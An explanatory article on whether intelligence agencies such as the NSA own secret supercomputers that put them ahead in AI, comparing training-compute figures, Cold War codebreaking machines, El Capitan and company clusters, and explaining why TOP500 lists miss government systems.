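# Do intelligence agencies have secret supercomputers that put them ahead in AI?

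## What would it mean for an intelligence agency to lead in AI?

Intelligence agencies are government bodies that collect and analyse information about other states and about threats such as terrorism, mostly in secret. A few also break codes, which takes an enormous amount of calculation, and for decades the largest of them were among the world's biggest buyers of supercomputers. The artificial intelligence (AI) of the 2020s also takes an enormous amount of calculation, which raises the question of whether these agencies own secret machines that have put them ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that build the best-known AI systems.

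An intelligence agency could be ahead in AI by owning more computing power for AI than anyone else, by having trained a better AI model than anyone else, or by getting to use a company's best model before others do. It could have any one of these advantages without the other two, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

### The agencies and the weapons laboratories

Most of the suspicion falls on the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks their codes and protects the US government's own communications. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at its compound in Fort Meade, Maryland (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, runs covert operations and writes assessments for the president. It needs codebreaking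 machines less than the NSA does, but it has many documents, recordings and images to sort. Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) does roughly the NSA's job and works closely with it. In China, the Ministry of State Security handles espionage abroad and counter-intelligence at home, while the armed forces run their own intelligence and interception units.

Nuclear weapons laboratories also do secret work on huge computers, but they are not intelligence agencies. The United States has three (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), all under the Department of Energy. They simulate how warheads age and explode, because the country stopped test explosions in 1992. Although the work is secret, the laboratories announce most of their computers and enter them in public rankings, and Congress pays for them through public budget lines. Intelligence agencies seldom disclose their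 computers in these ways. A giant computer at Livermore is therefore poor evidence about what the NSA owns.

### Compute, chips and clusters

In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation available or used. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A computer's speed is the number of these operations it can do each second, written FLOP/s, so FLOP and FLOP/s differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour.

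A speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format. Simulations of weather or warheads use 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 64 binary digits and keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits, because rounding errors would otherwise build up over millions of steps. AI training can use much less precise numbers. Much of it uses 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps only two or three decimal digits, and some now uses 8-bit. Less precise numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process many more of them per second. Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second and about 990 trillion 16-bit ones, nearly fifteen times as many. Comparing a scientific machine's 64-bit speed with an AI machine's 16-bit speed therefore greatly overstates the AI machine's relative speed.

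An AI chip is a processor built to do the matrix multiplications that AI models consist of. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) judged unfamiliar chips by whether they had support for low-precision number formats, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and enough memory speed to keep those circuits busy. An AI cluster is a large number of such chips, linked closely enough to train one large model together. The largest cluster that Pilz and colleagues found in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX. It had 200,000 chips and a combined speed of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The hardware cost about $7 billion, and the site drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

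### Training a model and running it

The AI models at issue here contain billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that developers set through training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts that text well. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

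Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model gives a great many answers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, divides developers' compute into research, training and inference. It also counts the users of chips separately from the owners, since many developers rent. A secret building full of AI chips might do nothing but inference, such as transcribing and translating intercepted calls with a model trained by a company. Proof that the building existed would not show whether the agency had ever trained a large model.

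The compute of a training run is the product of four numbers:

compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the run really achieves. It always falls well short of 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other; 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption for a large run. Colossus had 200,000 chips at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and ninety days last about 7.8 million seconds. So a ninety-day run on the whole cluster would come to:

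200,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7,800,000 s ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is slightly more than the largest training run on the public record, which according to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how long some well-known runs would take on the same 200,000 chips at the same utilisation.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 days |
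| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 to 6 days |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | 10²⁶ | 14 to 15 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 72 days |

In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI describes several ways outsiders can estimate such figures. For GPT-4 it multiplied chips by time, as above. For Llama it used the size of the model and of its training text. The usual rule is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one): two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Llama's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens give 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵. When a developer publishes neither hardware nor size, Epoch AI estimates the figure from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. If an agency trained a model in secret, its size and test scores would not be published, so outsiders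 would have to estimate the computation from the chips, the electricity and the time.

Some company may well have passed Grok 4's total, the largest known, without announcing it, because developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an exception on 4 December 2026, when he revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves open whether any took more. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Data centres have also grown. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or nearly one Grok 4 a month. By November 2026 the largest AI data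 centre in the world was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Three kinds of lead

Owning the most compute is the easiest kind of lead to define, but it would be very hard to achieve. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. All other companies, universities and governments shared the remaining 29 per cent. A Chinese agency would have a smaller national stock to draw on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the AI compute delivered since 2022 at about 10 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the United States.

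A great deal of AI compute is outside the frontier laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Most of the rest has known commercial owners, but nobody can rule out a large government user just by adding up what the famous laboratories use.

Training a model with more compute does not guarantee that it will be better. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had found through experiments. Those experiments also take a lot of compute, which the figures above leave out because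 "training compute" normally covers only the final run. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably used more in total.

A wealthy state could obtain the hardware for a single good training run. Under the assumptions used above, about 32,000 chips of the type used in Colossus would do 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days, and that is a sixth of the chips Colossus had in early 2025. But the agency would also need a training method, and the companies developed theirs through years of trial runs by some of the best-paid researchers in the world.

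To lead, an agency would also have to beat models that companies have not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. It says the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. An agency whose model beat everything on sale in December 2026 might therefore still be behind Anthropic. But an agency could also lead in a single area. A model that excelled at one kind of mathematics useful for codebreaking could be worth more to the NSA than a general assistant, and public tests of general ability would be a poor measure of that skill.

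The public evidence is strongest for a lead through early access. An agency that examines a company's model before release has a head start on everyone who must wait, and it doesn't need its own cluster. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. In August, DiMolfetta (2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*) reported that the agency wants access to "all" AI models and has a key role in the US government's voluntary testing programme. But this head start depends on the company's product, and the agency can lose it. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute over the company's standing as a government supplier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

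### Classified, unlisted and undisclosed systems

The word "secret" needs similar care, since people apply it to machines that have little in common.

A classified system is a computer that does secret work, whether or not the public knows it exists. One example is El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore publicised widely. In November 2024 it took first place in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It then moved to classified nuclear weapons work. Outsiders know its speed, maker and approximate price, but not what it calculates.

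An unlisted system is fast enough for a public ranking but absent from it. Its absence may have nothing to do with secrecy, because owners and vendors choose whether to submit results. Blue Waters, a supercomputer that the University of Illinois opened to researchers in 2013, never appeared in the TOP500 because its managers thought the ranking's test was a poor measure of useful work and declined to enter. Absence from a list is therefore very weak evidence of secrecy. Pilz and colleagues searched well beyond the rankings, but their dataset still covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and about 15 per cent of the chips that the largest companies held.

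An undisclosed system is one whose existence or size its owner has not made public. Outsiders can't name a current system that is completely concealed, so the clearest example is an old one. Early in 1944, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the wartime home of GCHQ's predecessor, began using an electronic computer called Colossus (xAI's cluster has the same name) to attack the German high command's messages. The British government kept it secret until the 1970s. For about thirty years, the public history of computing was therefore wrong about who had been ahead, and people commonly credited ENIAC, which the US Army unveiled in 1946, as the first electronic computer.

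### Why people suspect a hidden lead, and why others doubt it

The main reason for suspicion is precedent. The NSA once had computing power that few could match, and VandeHei notes that some of the best tools at Fort Meade have long been highly classified. Anthropic's disclosure about training compute provides a newer reason. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one commenter inferred that covert AI projects must be easier than the designers of a proposed international agreement had assumed, since frontier models take less compute than people thought and algorithmic advances seem to come more easily. Another replied that the strongest Claude models may be exceptions to the "most" in Anthropic's disclosure, and that its importance depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

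Doubters point to who owns the chips, which even the companies could not get enough of in 2026, and to the fact that the companies have been informing the NSA of advances, rather than the reverse. That year Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, the agency's own speciality. They had not broken it, but according to VandeHei the news alarmed the NSA, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work. Doubters argue that an agency with a large secret lead would not react this way. Someone more suspicious could reply that such an agency might feign surprise to hide its lead.

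## What did intelligence agencies build supercomputers for, and could those machines train AI?

The NSA has partly declassified the history behind its reputation for hidden computing power. In 2012 it released *NSA and the Supercomputer Industry*, an article from the winter 1995 issue of its secret in-house journal. The agency blacked out the name of the author, an assistant technical director in the Office of Cryptanalytic Processing. Kent Sieg, of the NSA's Center for Cryptologic History, covered a longer period in a short official history. Both authors worked for the agency and might well have flattered it, so their superlatives call for some caution. But they are specific about what the machines did, which largely determines whether such machines could train AI.

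### Sorting messages and breaking ciphers

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a secret number or setting that the sender and receiver share. Codebreakers try to recover the message without the key. They also have to find the messages worth attacking, which was hard in the early years because agencies intercepted so much. In the mid-1950s, listening posts around the world sent the NSA 37 tons of intercepted material a month. The agency spent more than $3 million on a machine called NOMAD to sort it, but the machine failed.

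In 1950 the US Navy's codebreakers received ATLAS, which had 2,700 vacuum tubes and cost nearly $1 million, and they used it on Soviet espionage messages from the Second World War. The NSA used IBM's HARVEST from 1962 to 1976, although it cost more and ran more slowly than planned. By 1968, according to Sieg, the agency had more than 100 computers covering five acres. No other American organisation had as many advanced machines, and probably no foreign one did either. The NSA divided its mainframes into six groups by task. One handled incoming communications, another processed electronic intelligence, and the largest worked on breaking ciphers.

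By 1995 the NSA used its supercomputers for four main tasks in codebreaking. Mathematicians used them for basic research on ciphers. When the agency intercepted traffic in a system it didn't recognise, analysts ran tests on the traffic to work out what kind of cipher it used, which the NSA calls diagnosis. They then used the computers to develop an attack. If the attack worked, computers ran it every day on new traffic to produce readable intelligence. A smaller share of the machines processed signals or helped to protect American ciphers.

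The 1995 author wrote that the NSA had built "the largest single-site, single-mission supercomputer complex in the world". That is a narrower claim than saying the NSA had more computing power than any other organisation, and outsiders could not check it. The TOP500's editors thought at the time that the agency belonged among the ten largest supercomputer sites, but they relied on indirect evidence.

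### Devices for a single cipher

Once codebreakers know how to attack a cipher, they may need to repeat one short calculation billions of times. A general-purpose computer can do this, but most of its circuitry isn't useful for the calculation. A special-purpose device contains only the circuits needed for the attack. An early example was the Navy's wartime Bombe, which National Cash Register built to break messages from the German Enigma machine. ALCATRAZ, WARLOCK, HECATE and others followed after the war, each working against one foreign system. The 1995 author explained that many later devices originated in breakthroughs made on supercomputers, so the two kinds of machine complemented each other.

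The simplest attack is to try every key. The American civilian encryption standard of the 1970s used a key of 56 binary digits (bits), which has 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible values. A device that tested a trillion keys a second would try them all in 20 hours. Each extra bit doubles the work. For a 128-bit key, now a common minimum, the same device would need about 10¹⁹ years, nearly a billion times the age of the universe. Larger machines help little, since one a hundred times faster offsets fewer than seven extra bits. Agencies therefore get the most from such devices when the cipher is old, the password is weak or mathematicians have found a shortcut.

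Details of a more recent codebreaking computer, WindsorGreen, became public by accident in December 2016, when a security researcher found hundreds of pages about it on an unprotected server at New York University. According to The Intercept's *NYU Accidentally Exposed Military Code-Breaking Computer Project to Entire Internet* (2017), the university, IBM and the Department of Defense ran the project together, and the documents date from 2005 to 2012. They don't name the NSA as the customer, but the experts who read them thought it was the obvious one. Documents from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, show that GCHQ looked into buying the previous model, WindsorBlue, and that Norway's intelligence service bought a system based on it.

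WindsorGreen's processor was an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one job. IBM expected it to perform at least twice as well as WindsorBlue's chip in half the area. Andrew Huang, a hardware researcher who reviewed the documents for The Intercept, believed that WindsorGreen was many orders of magnitude ahead of the fastest codebreaking machines he had known about. This is the best public evidence that the NSA and its partners had a hidden lead in computing in the 2010s, but only in one kind of calculation. The machine appears to have been very bad at everything else.

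### The best customer in a shrinking market

The NSA needed reprogrammable computers for research and diagnosis, and it bought most of the important ones from Seymour Cray, who founded his company in 1972. The agency acquired a Cray-1 in 1976. Its Cray X-MP of 1983 could do 420 million operations a second, which according to Sieg arguably made it the most powerful computer in the world. The Y-MP that replaced it in 1993 could do 2.67 billion.

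These were vector machines, which had a few very fast processors sharing a large memory. Each processor applied one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Massively parallel machines instead used hundreds of cheaper processors with separate memories. The NSA's first big one was FROSTBURG, a CM-5 that the Thinking Machines Corporation installed in 1991 for $25 million and doubled in size two years later. Its 512 nodes had a theoretical peak of about 65 billion operations a second. The agency used it for problems in higher mathematics until 1997, and it is now in the National Cryptologic Museum.

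FROSTBURG was on paper over twenty times as fast as Barney, yet the 1995 author still preferred vector machines for much of the work. Parallel machines lacked a large memory that every processor could reach equally fast, messages between processors were slow, and the software was immature. The NSA made very good use of its parallel machines, but doing so tied up its best programmers. It also had a library of Cray software that had taken close to $3 billion of effort to develop. Parallel machines were best suited to problems that split neatly into independent pieces, which were only a small fraction of the agency's work.

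This dependence on Cray became alarming because the market was collapsing. Worldwide revenue from high-performance computers fell from $2.9 billion in 1992 to $2.3 billion in 1993, and sales of systems costing more than $10 million were dropping by almost half each year. Sixteen American vendors had failed or left the business, and two more, including FROSTBURG's maker, were in bankruptcy proceedings. Of the four healthy American companies left, only Cray sold machines fast enough for the hardest ciphers, and the author admitted that the NSA alone could not keep Cray in business. The article recommended that the government treat the industry as critical to national defence, buy more machines, pay for research and relax export controls.

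The author also thought Cray was highly unlikely to go out of business within five years. Only months later, in 1996, Cray sold itself to Silicon Graphics. Tera, a company that had relied on research grants and had never sold a machine when the article appeared, bought the Cray business in 2000 and took over the name. Reason's *NSA 1990s Report Showcases Wildly Inaccurate Predictions About Computing's Future* treats the episode as proof that even the country's leading supercomputer user did not know where computing was heading. That is a little harsh, because the author did foresee that the huge cost of chip factories would favour processors with mass markets, and that customers in multimedia and entertainment would give Silicon Graphics an advantage. The graphics processing unit (GPU), which made modern AI training practical, grew out of the mass market for computer games.

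In the 1990s, the NSA could influence supercomputer designs because it was a large customer in a small industry. Vendors studied its problems and built features at its request. AI chip makers have less reason to do this for the NSA. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts the capital cost of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at $31.2 billion. That is more than thirteen times what the world spent on high-performance computers in 1993, or roughly six times after adjusting for inflation.

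### The secret track at Oak Ridge

In the early 2000s the US government tried to revive the high end of the supercomputer market with a programme called High Productivity Computing Systems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, led it, and the NSA took part. The programme aimed to build a computer capable of a petaflop, 10¹⁵ operations a second. Part of the work took place at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, on an open track and a secret one. The open track led to a Cray XT5 with a peak of about 1.3 petaflops. The secret track had its own building, the Multiprogram Research Facility, which cost $41 million and opened in 2006. The building's architects, Ware Malcomb, confirm that it exists and covers 218,000 square feet, but their *Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL)* describes only flexible laboratories and offices.

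Most of what the public knows about the work inside comes from the journalist James Bamford, who reported in *Wired* in 2012 that 318 people worked there. Bamford's sources said the staff had built a machine faster than the open one and designed it for codebreaking, perhaps against the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects most internet traffic. A former official called the breakthrough enormous.

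The NSA quite plausibly had a faster machine for its own purposes, since WindsorGreen dates from the same years. It is much less plausible that the machine could break AES. AES keys have at least 128 bits, so no increase in speed would be enough without a mathematical weakness in the cipher, and nobody has published one that comes close to making an attack practical.

Bamford also described plans for an exaflop machine (10¹⁸ operations a second) by 2018, in two new buildings that would use about 200 megawatts. Outsiders don't know whether the NSA met that date. The first publicly announced exascale system was Frontier, at the same laboratory, in 2022. If the NSA built one four years earlier, it had a substantial lead in general supercomputing, but the machine's usefulness for AI would depend on its processors.

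### What AI training needs from a machine

Training repeats one cycle hundreds of thousands of times. Each group of chips takes a different batch of text and multiplies it through the model's parameters to make predictions. The chips then work backwards through the model's layers to calculate how each parameter should change. Finally, they combine their corrections across the whole cluster and update the parameters. A machine suited to training therefore needs fast low-precision multiplication, plenty of fast memory, quick links between chips and software to coordinate the chips.

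A key-testing device has almost none of the hardware that AI training needs. Its circuits shift, swap and compare binary digits according to the rules of one cipher. Each circuit stores little more than the key it is testing and sends nothing to the others until it finds the right one. The chip doesn't run instructions, so it can't be reprogrammed to multiply matrices. Google's TPU is also an ASIC, but its designers wired it for the multiplications that AI needs. Bitcoin mining chips are ASICs that make guesses very quickly, and when mining companies moved into AI in the 2020s, they kept their buildings and power connections but had to install GPUs. An agency could likewise reuse the building and power connections of a hall full of key-testing devices, but it would have to replace the devices with GPUs.

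Some codebreaking hardware is more flexible. Security testers commonly guess passwords on ordinary GPUs, and an agency that did this at scale would own chips that can also run AI models. But it might not be able to train a large model. Password guessing splits into independent pieces, so the agency could have saved money by leaving out the fast links between chips that such training needs.

The old vector machines couldn't train a model like GPT-4, mainly because they were too slow. Like AI chips, they worked by doing the same operation on many numbers at once. But Barney would have needed about 250 million years at full speed to do GPT-4's training calculations, and FROSTBURG about ten million. A single H100 is about a thousand times as fast as FROSTBURG when both use 64-bit arithmetic, and about fifteen thousand times as fast when the H100 uses 16-bit. So nothing the NSA owned in the 1990s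 gives it an advantage in AI today, however far ahead it was then.

It is less clear whether processor-only clusters could train AI. These clusters have thousands of servers with central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in every computer, and they suit programs with many branches and irregular steps. They have far less computing power per server than GPU clusters. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists a cluster called Dane with 1,544 CPU-only servers and a peak of 10.7 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. Matrix, a newer Livermore cluster, reaches more than a third of that with 30 servers because they hold 112 H100 GPUs. Each Matrix server can also read its GPU memory about twenty times as fast as a Dane server can read its main memory.

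CPUs have been catching up with GPUs. China's LineShine, which took first place in the TOP500 in June 2026, uses no GPUs. The core count in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) works out at 45,360 processors, and IT-Online reports a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops. That makes about 60 trillion operations a second per processor, close to an H100's 67 trillion. But an H100 is almost fifteen times faster in 16-bit arithmetic because it has special circuits for multiplying matrices. A processor without such circuits typically gains only about fourfold, because four 16-bit numbers fit in the space of one 64-bit number. If LineShine lacks these circuits and gains fourfold, it would need more than three and a half years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. It could be much faster if it has them, as some recent CPUs do.

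Some government users still want mostly CPUs. In late 2025 Oak Ridge National Laboratory invited bids, for an unnamed user, to build a machine with GPUs in only a quarter of its nodes. A fast secret supercomputer may therefore be poorly suited to AI because its owner bought it for other work.

Many older machines had too little memory to train large AI models, regardless of their speed. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, its latest correction, and the more precise copies and running averages that keep training stable. Training Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, this way would need about 6.5 trillion bytes, not counting intermediate results, while Barney had 32 billion. Data also has to reach the processors quickly. The 1995 author warned that high theoretical speeds are of little use "if the processors are starved for data".

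The links have to carry a full set of corrections, which for Llama 3.1 comes to 810 billion bytes at two bytes each. A single 200-gigabit link would need 32 seconds to move it, so large clusters divide the load among thousands of links and send the results of one layer while still calculating the next. Supercomputers built for physics handle this kind of traffic well, because neighbouring processors simulating an explosion must also exchange results at every step. Some codebreaking requires similar exchanges. Factoring the huge numbers behind the RSA cipher, for example, ends with an enormous system of equations that a tightly linked machine solves best. That calculation uses single binary digits, though, so a machine built for it might have suitable links for AI but lack the arithmetic hardware that AI needs.

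AI researchers write their programs in frameworks such as PyTorch, which works best on Nvidia's chips because most developers have used those for years. The NSA's collection of Cray programs would not help with AI training. But in 2023 Oak Ridge researchers got test versions of very large language models running on part of Frontier, which uses chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. The runs reached between 32 and 38 per cent of the chips' rated speed, close to the 40 per cent that is usual for company clusters. The trials were short, but they showed that a scientific supercomputer with recent GPUs can train large models.

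### El Capitan as a test case

Nobody outside the government has reliable specifications for the NSA's current machines. El Capitan at Livermore is a useful substitute because it does secret work, ranked first in the TOP500 as recently as 2025, and has hardware details that the laboratory publishes. It also has a link to the Cray computers the NSA used to favour, since its maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, bought Cray in 2019 and sells its supercomputers under that name.

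El Capitan uses AMD's MI300A, a chip that combines a CPU and a GPU. HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* (2025) gives the number of chips as 43,808, while Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 44,544. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 11,340,000 cores for the machine. AMD puts 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU compute units on each chip, and dividing the TOP500 total by 252 gives exactly 45,000 chips. The three counts are within 3 per cent of each other, so the choice hardly affects the result.

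AMD rates the MI300A at 980.6 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, almost the same as an H100. With Livermore's own count, the whole machine has a peak of:

44,544 × 9.806 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

At 40 per cent utilisation it would achieve about 1.75 × 10¹⁹. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would then take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.75 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or about eleven months

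xAI's Colossus, as it was in early 2025, would have needed about ten weeks. Company clusters have grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI measures them in H100 equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines by the peak performance of one H100. By late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated, Colossus 2 had 1.475 million of them and the Abilene site 1.019 million. El Capitan has about 44,000.

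| Machine | Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 66 days | 11 months |
| Colossus (early 2025) | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 14 to 15 days | 72 days |
| OpenAI's Abilene site (November 2026) | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 14 days |
| Colossus 2 (November 2026) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 2 days | 10 days |

The times for the two newest sites are lower limits because a data centre might not use all its chips for one training run (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026), and several companies share Colossus 2. The estimates are also based partly on satellite images and permits, so they may be inaccurate. But Colossus 2 is more than thirty times as fast as El Capitan, and such errors could not close that gap.

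When El Capitan reached first place in the TOP500 in November 2024, the original Colossus already had 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That gave Colossus more than twice El Capitan's 16-bit speed. The TOP500 ranks computers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, where each of El Capitan's MI300A chips is nearly twice as fast as an H100 at multiplying matrices.

The machine has more than enough memory, with about 6 × 10¹⁵ bytes, almost a thousand times what Llama 3.1 would need for its parameters and corrections. Its links are also adequate, although its Slingshot network provides 200 gigabits a second per connection, while company clusters of H100s commonly provide 400. If slower links and less familiar software halved utilisation to 20 per cent, training would take nearly two years instead of eleven months.

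Keeping the machine running for that long might be harder. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood records in *El Capitan* that the machine's first ranking test lasted an hour and three quarters. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, it counted more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If El Capitan's chips failed at the same rate, a run on the whole machine would stop about once every 70 minutes. Engineers cope by saving the model's state often and restarting from the last copy, but the lost time adds up. Livermore would also have to suspend its weapons simulations during the run.

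The middle column of the table is more favourable to the government. Most of Anthropic's Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and El Capitan could do that much in a little over two months. So the United States already has a classified machine fast enough for the final training run of a very good model. But it is too slow to keep up with companies that can do the same run in days and spend the rest of the year on experiments.

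The government is planning more space for such machines. In January 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Architect Engineering Design Support Opportunities* presented a project for a new classified computing building. The laboratory has since published a specification sheet, *Government Computing Facility*, which describes a building of about 329,000 square feet with two data halls and 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. The building must meet the intelligence community's security standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive information. That suggests an intelligence customer, although the laboratory doesn't name one.

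If cooling took a fifth of the full 100 megawatts and AI chips as efficient as Abilene's used the rest, the building could hold about 100,000 H100 equivalents. Together they would be more than twice as fast as El Capitan and could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. The building could equally well hold CPUs or codebreaking devices. Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects to award the construction contract, worth about $200 million, in March 2027, so the building cannot be the source of any current lead.

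## Why do public lists such as TOP500 miss government computers?

The NSA's entry in the TOP500 consists of seven machines, the newest from 1996, although the agency obviously kept buying computers after that. The gap results from how the editors compile the list, and several of the causes are unrelated to secrecy.

### How a machine gets on the list

The TOP500 began as market research. The German computer scientist Hans Meuer had counted the main manufacturers' vector machines every year since 1986, and in 1993 he and his colleagues replaced those counts with a list of the 500 fastest computers. According to TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives*, Meuer's group wanted to show manufacturers and users how many systems there were, where they were located and what people used them for.

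An entry now starts with a run of Linpack. The machine solves a system of n linear equations in n unknowns by elimination, swapping rows along the way to keep rounding errors small. This takes about ⅔n³ operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the score. In the June 2026 data file by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), the value of n for first-placed LineShine is 37,647,359, which gives:

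⅔ × (3.76 × 10⁷)³ ≈ 3.6 × 10²² operations

3.6 × 10²² ÷ (2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours

The coefficients alone fill about 11 × 10¹⁵ bytes of memory, so the machine can do little else in the meantime.

The owner or vendor then fills in a form. TOP500 asks for the manufacturer, model, customer's full name, location, year of installation, field of application, number of processors and memory. For the November 2026 list, the deadline was 24 October, and the machine had to be in place by 1 November.

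TOP500's editors compare each entry with other sources and pick a random sample for closer checks. For each machine in the sample, they ask whoever submitted the information to put them directly in touch with the site. Prometeus, the company that operates the list, can refuse or delete any entry without giving a reason.

Public lists such as TOP500 can miss government computers because taking part is voluntary. Jack Dongarra, the editor who collects the Linpack results, told *New Scientist* in June 2022, "If they don't send it in it doesn't get entered," and added, "I can't force them" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are the World's Most Powerful Supercomputers Operating In Secret?*).

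TOP500's editors used to be less strict about where their information came from. They sent questionnaires to manufacturers, computational scientists and other experts, and borrowed from other people's published lists. If they had no Linpack result for a machine, they could estimate one from measured results for two sizes of the same model, or use the score of the next smaller system. TOP500 still describes its table as the 500 most powerful commercially available systems "known to us". A secret owner could therefore be listed without running the test or sending in a form, because a vendor or a well-informed outsider had reported the sale, and this may be how the NSA got on the list.

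### Owners with no reason to enter

An intelligence agency has good reasons to stay off the list. Submitting a machine to TOP500 would reveal its make, size and location to foreign intelligence services, and its score would help them judge which ciphers the agency could attack. Simon McIntosh-Smith, a supercomputing specialist at the University of Bristol, told *New Scientist* that some American security agencies have machines that would top the list.

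The remark has been widely repeated, for instance in the World Economic Forum's *These are the world's top 10 fastest supercomputers* (2022), but the quoted version does not include a machine's name or speed. The top machine on the June 2022 list reached about 1.1 exaflops, so the claim fits Bamford's report that the NSA planned an exaflop machine by 2018. But Bamford's article was ten years old by then and every supercomputing specialist could have read it, so it would be risky to treat the two as independent evidence.

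Even the fastest machine on the list can join it late, as LineShine did. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) calls it "a previously unlisted system", and the data file gives its installation year as 2025. Unless its builders finished it in the last weeks of that year, it could have entered the November 2025 list but did not. Most Chinese owners had stopped submitting by 2022. China had only 18 systems on the November 2026 list, compared with 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

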